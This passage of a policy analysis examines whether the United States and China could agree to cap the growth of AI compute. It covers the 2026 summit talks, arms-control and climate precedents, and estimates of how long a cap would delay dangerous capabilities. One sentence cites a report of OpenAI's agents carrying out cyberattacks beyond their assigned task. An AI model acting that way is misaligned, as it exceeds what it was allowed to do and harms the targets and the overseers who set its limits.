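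The most specific result concerned the military use of AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

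By early December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong suggested that the governments put the channel into operation by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

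The US tightened its export policy during these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule reduces China's access to the rented foreign data centers that had supplemented its own compute. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. China would therefore be negotiating a limit on its compute growth with a country that was also restricting that growth through export controls.

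Experts disagree about how much the dialogue can achieve. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda of the May summit because people could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe no matter where it was built. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. A compute limit would require more of them, because officials would also have to count chips and let the other side check the count. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, as summarized in the newsletter aisafetychina, puts reciprocity first among her conditions for cooperation, by which she means mutual exchange on matters such as incident reports and methods for testing models. Such exchanges are easier to arrange than reciprocal limits,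 because two countries with very different numbers of chips can disagree about what equal treatment means.

### Two readings of Chinese intentions

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an effective agreement on AI safety is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. McGuire led American AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing before the Beijing summit in May, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States.

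McGuire first cites the only official dialogue on AI that the United States and China held under Biden, in 2024. By his account, the United States sent technical experts to describe shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also points to China's long refusal to accept substantive nuclear arms control with the United States. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI capabilities the same way. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements within nine months.

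McGuire sees three ways to change China's position:

- The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then kept an agreement.
- It could tighten the controls to widen its lead to 18 or 24 months, until China wanted limits on American AI for its own protection.
- It could wait for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing.

He recommends the second course, along with a dialogue restricted to safety. The November rule on remote access is a step in that direction, since cloud access was one of the loopholes he wanted to close.

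MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) offers some evidence that China might accept a limit. The memo collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in favor of controlling AI. Xi had called that month for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and in 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

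The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough to discuss it in public, but poor evidence that they would accept a particular limit. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and selected the statements to show that China might cooperate. Most of the officials called for frameworks, warning systems and discussions at the UN, which would require little of China. In the quotations, no one mentions compute or offers to give anything up. The memo also predates the foreign ministry's hostile response in September.

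The scientists in the memo go further, but their position is easier for a trailing power to hold. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would in effect have been an absolute cap, set at a level no Chinese model had yet reached. His signature shows that someone in a trailing country can support an absolute limit when it would restrict the leader most.

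The two readings are compatible on most of the facts, since a government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still refuse a limit that would keep it behind. McGuire's argument also applies more narrowly than his conclusion suggests. He expects China to reject "meaningful constraints on its ability to close the gap". An equal growth-rate cap would be such a constraint, even though it is a relative limit. A common absolute cap at the American level would let China catch up, so by his reasoning China should prefer it.

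McGuire's remedy, tighter controls, is less certain than his diagnosis. The controls might persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot win the race, or they might confirm Global Times' charge that Americans use safety as a pretext for holding China back. China may also rely more on its own chips in response. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that US rules let them buy under license, because China was trying to develop its own. He had an interest in presenting American policy as moderate, but a lack of orders would be consistent with China's earlier restrictions on H20 imports. If Beijing cares more about building a domestic chip industry than about having more chips, an American offer to sell it more would give it little reason to sign.

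### What China would gain or lose

A limit's appeal to a trailing power depends on what that power expects to happen without it. The table compares the ratio of American to Chinese compute after five years under several arrangements. The starting ratio is seven to one, and American compute is assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year without an agreement. In the first column of ratios, Chinese compute can grow by only 46 percent a year, roughly what Huawei's planned output would allow. In the second, it could grow 3.3-fold a year, which would require a huge rise in imports or domestic production.

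| Arrangement | Ratio if China can grow 46% a year | Ratio if China can grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | About 100 to 1 | Less than 2 to 1 |
| Both may grow by 0.2 OOM a year | About 11 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Each stays at its own present total | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Both may go up to the present American total | About 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If Chinese leaders expected slow growth, every arrangement in the table would leave them closer to the United States than no agreement would. If they expected fast growth, they would be better off refusing an equal growth-rate cap, because they could nearly catch up without it. The calculation makes McGuire's point about expectations more precise. The level of the limit also matters more than its form, since one of the two absolute caps is the best outcome for China and the other keeps the gap at its present size.

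China would care about more than the ratio. A government might refuse a freeze at its own present total because it wanted more compute for hospitals, factories and the army, even if the leader's total were also frozen. It might also accept a poor ratio in exchange for something else, such as access to chipmaking machines. And Chinese leaders may doubt that the United States would keep the agreement, which would make the first column less attractive to them than it looks from the arithmetic alone.

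China's political system would make such a bargain easier in one respect. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, explains that Beijing enters negotiations with a single state position, while American negotiators must deal with courts, companies and public opinion. But she also describes fear on both sides that slowing down would mean losing, and a 2017 Chinese plan to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. An agreement that fixed the ratio at seven to one, whatever its form, would be hard to reconcile with that goal.

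### Other countries that were behind

The claim that trailing powers accept only relative limits is false if even one has accepted an absolute cap. Two cases from arms control resemble the situation in AI, and two from climate policy show who chooses relative limits voluntarily.

| Country and date | Position at the time | What it accepted | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | Behind the United States and Britain at sea | 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, against 525,000 for each of the others | Absolute cap |
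| China, 1996 | Behind the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons | No more nuclear test explosions | Absolute cap at zero |
| United States, 2002 | Richest country and largest emitter | 18% less greenhouse gas per unit of GDP in ten years | Intensity target |
| India, 2009–2022 | Fast-growing developing country | 20–25% less emissions per unit of GDP than in 2005, later raised to 45% | Intensity target |

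**Japan** accepted a lower fixed limit than the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty capped the total tonnage of five countries' largest warships, and Japan's cap was 60 percent of the American one. Its delegates had asked for 70 percent but settled for less because the United States could afford to build far more ships, so the ratio would probably have become worse for Japan without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands. Japan's position resembled the first column of the table above, in which a trailing power expects to lose the race.

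The arrangement lasted about fourteen years. A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships and angered Japanese nationalists, one of whom shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every major navy. The Americans and British refused, Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the limits ended two years later. Japan still wanted an absolute cap at that point, but it objected to a permanently lower one for itself.

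R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses Japan's exit from the naval treaty to argue against any binding limit on American AI. It says that the countries that had kept to the treaty were left with navies organized around rules Japan no longer followed. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons program. The Soviet case is more worrying for compute because the violation was hidden, whereas Japan openly gave two years' notice. R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is true of capability, which no simple count can measure. Compute is closer to tonnage, although outsiders' estimates of China's stock are still rough.

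China is also much further behind the United States in compute than Japan was in naval tonnage. Japan could tell its public that it had 60 percent of the American tonnage, whereas China has about 15 percent of American compute. Chinese leaders would find a freeze at that level harder to defend, even if they expected to fall further behind without it.

China accepted a complete ban on nuclear tests once it had finished its own. It exploded its last device on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. A ban favored the countries with the most test data, since they could use that data to check and improve weapons by computer simulation. China signed anyway, but it has never ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

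The timing supports a weaker version of the claim about relative limits. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so China had almost four more years to complete the work it considered necessary. An agreement with separate peak dates would work in much the same way, with the leader stopping first. But the limit China signed was absolute and the same for everyone, and it left China with far less testing experience than its rivals. The comparison with AI fails on whether China could decide that it has enough. A country needs only a limited number of tests to build a reliable warhead, but nobody has named an amount of compute beyond which more would be of no use.

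China's statements on military AI fit the same pattern. In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That rule is a flat prohibition that applies equally to both countries. McGuire considers it a special case, because he doubts that either government would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. If the Shenzhen meeting, as Bessent describes it, led to a written agreement, McGuire would be partly wrong. Each side gives up little under such rules as long as neither wants to delegate the decision to AI anyway, so they are weaker evidence about a compute limit than the naval and nuclear cases are.

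**The United States** shows that a ratio can also appeal to a country that isn't catching up. In February 2002, a year after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, President George W. Bush promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by 18 percent in ten years. His administration expected a fall of 14 percent without the new policy, so the target would have put emissions only about 5 percent below business as usual. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year, total emissions could rise by 10 percent over the decade and still meet the target. A government that wants its economy to keep growing and wants to appear to act can choose an intensity target whether it is ahead or behind. The US example supports neither half of the claim about trailing powers, and it makes China's choice in 2009 look less like a result of being behind.

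India is the best evidence for the claim. In 2009 it pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 20 to 25 percent from the 2005 level by 2020. In 2015 it pledged a cut of 33 to 35 percent by 2030, and in 2022 it raised this to 45 percent. Throughout, it accepted no cap on its total emissions, apart from a 2021 promise to reach net zero by 2070. Predictable costs are unlikely to explain this preference, since on Newell and Pizer's figures an intensity target makes India's effort harder to predict. The target's leniency is a better explanation. By the government's account, India had cut intensity by 33 percent by 2019, which met the lower end of its original 2030 target eleven years early.

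Other developing countries have chosen differently. Brazil promised in 2015 to bring its total emissions 37 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. Much of that cut had already happened because deforestation had slowed sharply. Brazil, too, accepted an absolute limit when it did not expect the limit to constrain it.

A trailing power may therefore accept an absolute cap as well as a relative limit. Japan and China both accepted absolute caps while they were behind, Japan because it expected to fall further behind without the treaty and China because it had finished the tests it wanted. These cases still support the more modest claim that a trailing power will resist a limit that leaves it worse off than it expects to be without one. Relative limits are often acceptable because they are loose, but a trailing power may reject a strict relative limit and accept a generous absolute cap.

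The claim that a trailing power would accept relative limits is plausible for compute but unproven. China and India both proposed such limits for emissions, with targets close to what they expected to do anyway. For the same reason, China would probably accept a growth-rate cap that left its planned chip production untouched, but probably not one that held it at a seventh of American compute while its leaders still hoped to catch up.

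### Whether the leader would accept a narrower gap

The limits most attractive to China are those that let it catch up, but American officials ruled that out in almost every statement they made in 2026. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The same day, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". In September he had told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the United States had to beat China, and had called fears about AI a hoax, according to Mint.

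The administration also distrusts international rules as such. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA reports that Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. A compute limit with foreign inspectors would clearly be the kind of rule both men reject.

Trump's position has softened somewhat since September. According to Frudd, he said after Shenzhen that both governments wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Capping growth in installed compute at 0.2 OOM a year might well do that, since much of Nvidia's expected output could not be installed. His officials also disagree about how far to hold China back. KJZZ says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors chip sales to China and Bessent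 is more hawkish. Trump wants to sell China only older chips and has said he would be content to sell none, though he recognizes that China would then make its own.

Domestic politics could still lead the United States to seek a limit. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited data center construction, according to KJZZ. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A government that had to slow construction at home would have good reason to ask China for a limit in return. In 1922, the United States similarly had a naval building program that would have given it the world's most powerful fleet, but Congress was unwilling to pay for all of it, so American negotiators traded away ships the country might never have built. AI companies, however, pay for most of their own data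 centers and would lobby to keep building them.

The United States would also have to decide whether to protect its current lead or the larger one it might otherwise gain. If China could grow its compute by only 46 percent a year, an equal growth-rate cap would still let the American lead widen from seven to one to about 11 to one. American negotiators would give up none of their current lead, but they would give up a great deal compared with the 100 to one that might follow without an agreement. Such a cap is compatible with Bessent's demand to stay ahead, but not with McGuire's strategy of widening the lead as far as possible.

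An equal growth-rate cap could therefore suit both governments if each was pessimistic about the race. China would have to expect to fall much further behind soon, and the United States would have to fear that its lead would disappear or that AI would become uncontrollable before the lead brought any benefit. At the end of 2026, leaders in both countries were expressing optimism instead. American officials expected to stay ahead, and McGuire thought Chinese leaders still believed they could catch up.

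## Estimating how much risk a growth limit removes

Even if both governments accepted a cap on the growth of compute, it might not make AI much safer. Under one set of assumptions, the cap would delay a dangerous capability by more than seven years, and under another by little more than one. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how fast algorithms improve and whether that progress requires more chips. The delay lowers risk only if people make good use of it.

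### How harm rises with compute

Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, by about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes on the usual estimate. The 11.2 billion tonnes that China emitted from energy and industry in 2020 therefore added about 0.005°C. If China had emitted a tenth less, it would have avoided a tenth of that warming, even if it had missed every larger target. Each tonne avoided still helps, although the damage may rise less steadily than the warming, since an ice sheet can reach a point beyond which it keeps melting.

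Many of the dangers people expect from AI would appear when a model crosses some level of capability. For example, the risk of a model helping a novice make a deadly virus is small until the model can guide them through the process, however much compute went into it, and large after that. Under a growth-rate cap, models would still reach that level, but later.

There is some evidence for sudden leaps in ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, but its practical abilities sometimes jump. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training.

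Critics reply that such leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit. On a measure that gives partial credit, the same models improve gradually. The article answers that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, as when measuring whether a self-driving car crashes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a smoother relation. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and finds that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This is good evidence about average capability, but one dangerous skill can still improve suddenly while the average rises smoothly.

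Even a smooth relation of this kind differs from the one between emissions and warming. If chips multiply effective compute by five each year and algorithms multiply it by three, a country with 10 percent less compute is only about two weeks behind. If training compute grew by 0.2 OOM a year instead of fivefold, the largest training run after five years would be 99.7 percent smaller. But if risk rose with the logarithm of effective compute, the increase in risk would be only 42 percent smaller. Reporting operations avoided, as governments report tonnes avoided, would therefore greatly overstate the limit's success.

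*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects depend mostly on how fast people adopt it, and that large economic and social changes will take decades. On this view a growth limit would do little, because existing models would keep spreading. The essay adds that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Its argument fits AI's effects on employment better than accidents inside AI companies, which can happen without wide adoption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes one such accident, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

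### The delay from slower growth in compute

Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away, the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and a cap then cuts that growth to 0.2 OOM, a factor of 1.58. Without better algorithms, developers need 5³, or 125, times today's compute. The time they need under the cap is:

t = log 125 / log 1.58 = 2.10 / 0.20 = 10.5 years

Now let algorithms improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows 15-fold without the cap and 4.75-fold with it:

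t = 3 × log 15 / log 4.75 = 3.53 / 0.677 = 5.2 years

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the figures are 30-fold and 9.5-fold:

t = 3 × log 30 / log 9.5 = 4.43 / 0.978 = 4.5 years

The delay is therefore 7.5 years without algorithmic progress, 2.2 years with threefold progress and 1.5 years with sixfold progress. In general, for a capability T years away, physical growth of g without the cap and r with it, and algorithmic progress of a:

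t = T × (log g + log a) / (log r + log a)

The cap can slow a smaller share of progress when algorithms improve faster. The formula assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when developers have fewer chips.

The delay also depends on how fast training runs would grow without the cap. If they were going to grow only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the cap would delay a capability three years away by 0.9 years with threefold algorithmic progress and by 0.6 years with sixfold.

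A developer can also weaken a cap on installed compute by putting more of its chips into a single training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. A developer in that position could raise the share to 50 percent and get a run five times as large from the same chips. With threefold algorithmic progress, this would reduce the delay from 2.2 years to 1.2, unless running fewer experiments slowed that progress.

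### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves performance. The researchers counted any improvement between models from different years that compute didn't explain as algorithmic progress. Two of the families implied gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the newest implied 20-fold. The central estimate was sixfold, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

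Anson Ho has since raised his own figure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, he guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, particularly for the later stages of training that teach models to reason at length.

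Some other estimates are lower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate progress at about 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or gains of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a much higher estimate. It looks at the models that use the least compute to match a capability others have already reached.

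| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Stated range | Delay under the cap, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | – | 2.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, for catching up | About 60-fold | – | 0.8 years |

MIRI's figure matters more for how fast a capability spreads than for when it first appears. Suppose the first model with a dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 60-fold a year, others could train an equivalent with 10²⁴ FLOP about 13 months later. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take two years, and if threefold, a little over four. A growth-rate cap delays the first such model but does little to slow its spread afterward, because others need less compute every year to train an equivalent.

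### Whether better algorithms require more compute

The calculation so far would badly understate the delay if researchers needed ever more compute to find better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. In their model, progress in algorithms depends only on the compute available for experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

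In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the speed of algorithmic progress doesn't affect the length of the delay. Cutting compute growth from 0.70 to 0.20 OOM a year slows all progress 3.5-fold, so a capability three years away would take 10.5 years, the same as if algorithms never improved. They also sketch a version in which human researchers contribute to progress. With their figures for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, the same capability would take about eight years.

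Part of the model has been tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Within each family, time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, across about four orders of magnitude. But the algorithms stay the same within a family, so this test can't show that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and the proportional slowdown still rests mainly on an assumption.

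Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of a link with compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations saved little compute. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design, with the transformers that developers use today. This gain grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The second gain that depended on scale came from a better balance between model size and training data. Measured in logarithms, these two made up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

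Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be old inventions becoming more useful as training runs get larger. A cap on training compute would slow those gains. The study's weakness is that its experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while its conclusions extend to 10²³.

Two observations suggest that the link is only partial. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale that hardly requires a large cluster. They also suggest that the rapid growth of compute may have led researchers to favor methods that work best at large scale. Under a cap, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need little compute.

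The table shows when the capability would arrive under the 0.2 OOM cap. In the middle column, half of algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute and half continues as before.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Independent of compute | Half depends on compute | All depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.0 years | 7.6 years | 10.5 years |
| 3-fold | 5.2 years | 7.0 years | 10.5 years |
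| 6-fold | 4.5 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 4.2 years | 6.0 years | 10.5 years |

The evidence most plausibly supports a partial link between compute and algorithmic progress, which would put the delay at three to four years. But if compute speeds up that progress by allowing more experiments, the cap has to cover experiments too. If it limited only the largest training run, developers could still run as many smaller ones as their chips allow, and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before.

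### AI systems that do the research

AI systems already write much of the code at AI companies, and if they take over more of the research, algorithms could improve much faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

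Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate assumes that a given percentage increase in effort yields the same percentage gain in efficiency. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff report that using Claude has made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point, which is too little for a self-sustaining loop. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate and is probably too high.

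That result is less reassuring if algorithms improve faster than threefold a year. With Epoch AI's guess of tenfold and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

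A cap would cause much less delay once such an acceleration began. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year until models have made two-thirds of the progress toward the dangerous capability, and AI systems then take over the research and raise the rate to 30-fold. Without a cap, the first stage takes two years and the second about six and a half months. With compute growth capped at 0.2 OOM a year, the first stage takes nearly three and a half years and the second eight and a half months. The cap adds about 20 months in total, but only about two of them come after AI takes over the research, so a cap that began at that point would add only those two months.

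This example assumes that AI researchers do not need more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption with two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite results. Research labor could easily replace compute in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier. The need for human labor may also slow progress. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of many interdependent tasks, so the tasks only people can do limit the pace until AI can do them too.

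AI systems that do research also run on chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running its coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A cap on installed compute would therefore restrain these systems more than a cap on training runs would. Amodei's proposed waiting period would act even more directly on the loop of AI systems improving AI.

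### Whether safety work makes use of the time

A delay lowers the risk from a dangerous capability only if people become better prepared for it in the meantime. Suppose safety researchers have a fixed chance each year of solving the problem that makes the capability dangerous. The table gives the probability that the problem is still unsolved when the capability arrives. The annual chances are illustrative, not estimates.

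| Yearly chance of a solution | Arrival after 3 years (no cap) | After 5.2 years | After 10.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 85% | 73% |
| 10% | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| 30% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% | 6% | 1% | Less than 1% |

A delay of about two years helps most when the problem is moderately hard. It lowers the chance that the problem goes unsolved by 15 to 18 percentage points in the middle rows and by only 5 or 6 points in the others. Two more years are rarely enough to solve a very hard problem, and researchers would probably have solved an easy one without the delay.

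Amodei's position resembles the middle rows. In the September essay that The Indian Express quotes, he wrote that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two", and that this would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models follow human intentions. Karnofsky's position is closer to the top row. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he warns that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He therefore recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. A growth limit would also give companies more time to correct these commitments between generations of models.

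One objection is that a limit would also slow safety research, which needs the newest models and plenty of chips. If it slowed safety work exactly as much as capabilities, the 10 percent row would show 73 percent on both dates and the limit would have achieved nothing. Amodei answers that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which researchers have barely begun to use. That seems right for research on how models behave and work internally, but less convincing for dangers that appear only in models nobody has built yet.

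Companies might also spend the extra time on products. A growth limit doesn't prevent this, so an agreement would also need to require safety work, for example through the tests and thresholds that Amodei proposes. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run shows what such a condition could look like. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment isn't good enough by January.

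Some critics think no slowdown is enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. If people can never learn to control such AI, only a permanent ban helps, because any finite delay ends with the same danger. But a ban needs a legal definition of such AI, and legislators could write one while growth is slower.

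Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress would also postpone new medicines and other benefits. They advise the US government to prepare for a slowdown now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. For compute, these could include counting chips and testing methods of inspection. But a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before imposing a cap may not act until AI is already doing the research, when a cap would help least.

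Countries outside an agreement also limit the useful delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap aimed at a seven-year delay would therefore have to cover more than two countries.

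### The jump when a limit ends

The emissions avoided under a climate agreement stay out of the atmosphere after it lapses, but much of the benefit of a compute agreement can be lost when it lapses, because developers can use the compute overhang at once.

A cap of 0.2 OOM a year on the growth of training runs might last four years while the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest run would grow 6.3-fold and the stock 39-fold, and algorithms that improve threefold a year would gain a factor of 81. When the cap ended, a developer who gave the largest run the same share of chips as before could raise its effective compute to 39 × 81, or about 3,160 times the starting level. The dangerous capability needs 3,375 times, so it would arrive soon after the fourth year, instead of at 5.2 years if the cap had continued. The four-year cap would have delayed it by little more than a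 year.

The sudden jump in compute could do more harm than the lost time. The largest run would grow more than sixfold in a single step, leaving safety researchers no models of intermediate size to learn from. The jump could be larger still if developers had accumulated ideas that work only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms yield nothing until training compute catches up. In that case a cap causes a long delay, but unused algorithms accumulate during the delay.

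Defenders of a limit can correctly reply that, even if it ends badly, the capability arrives no sooner than the three years it would have taken without one. But a gradual approach after three years might be safer than a leap after four. A better answer is to cap installed compute too. The stock would then also have grown only 6.3-fold, effective compute would be about 15 percent of what the capability requires, and developers would need roughly another 11 months at 2.5-fold growth in chips to reach it. Governments could lengthen this delay further by raising the cap in steps, as Finke proposes, and testing the models at each step before allowing the next.

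### Racing or bargaining as the gap narrows

A limit that let China catch up could make both countries more reckless. If it cut the leader's advantage from nine months to three, the leader could spend at most three months on extra safety work before its rival caught up, instead of nine. Scher and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, in which developers who fear the result continue because they expect others to.

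Competition among American companies may illustrate how this works. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to stay ahead for the sake of safety, it also gives others a reason to race.

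Slower growth partly answers this worry, because it stretches a lead in time. If the largest American run has seven times the compute of the largest Chinese one and both countries use the same algorithms, the lead in months is:

12 × log 7 / log (yearly growth in effective compute)

At 15-fold growth a year, the United States leads China by about 9 months. At 4.75-fold growth, under an equal cap of 0.2 OOM, the same ratio of American to Chinese compute gives a lead of 15 months. The ratio could fall to about three to one before the lead became shorter than it is now. If China had half as much compute as the United States, the lead would still be about five months. Negotiators could therefore let China close much of the gap in chips while leaving the United States nearly as much time for caution as it has today.

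A narrower gap could also make the two countries more willing to bargain, though it could make a failure to agree more dangerous. Suppose each side values winning the race at 1, losing it or suffering a disaster at 0, and an agreement at 0.5, and that a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, from racing, so it refuses the agreement. At even odds it expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so it accepts. But if talks failed at even odds and both sides then neglected safety, doubling the chance of disaster to 40 percent, each would expect only 0.3.

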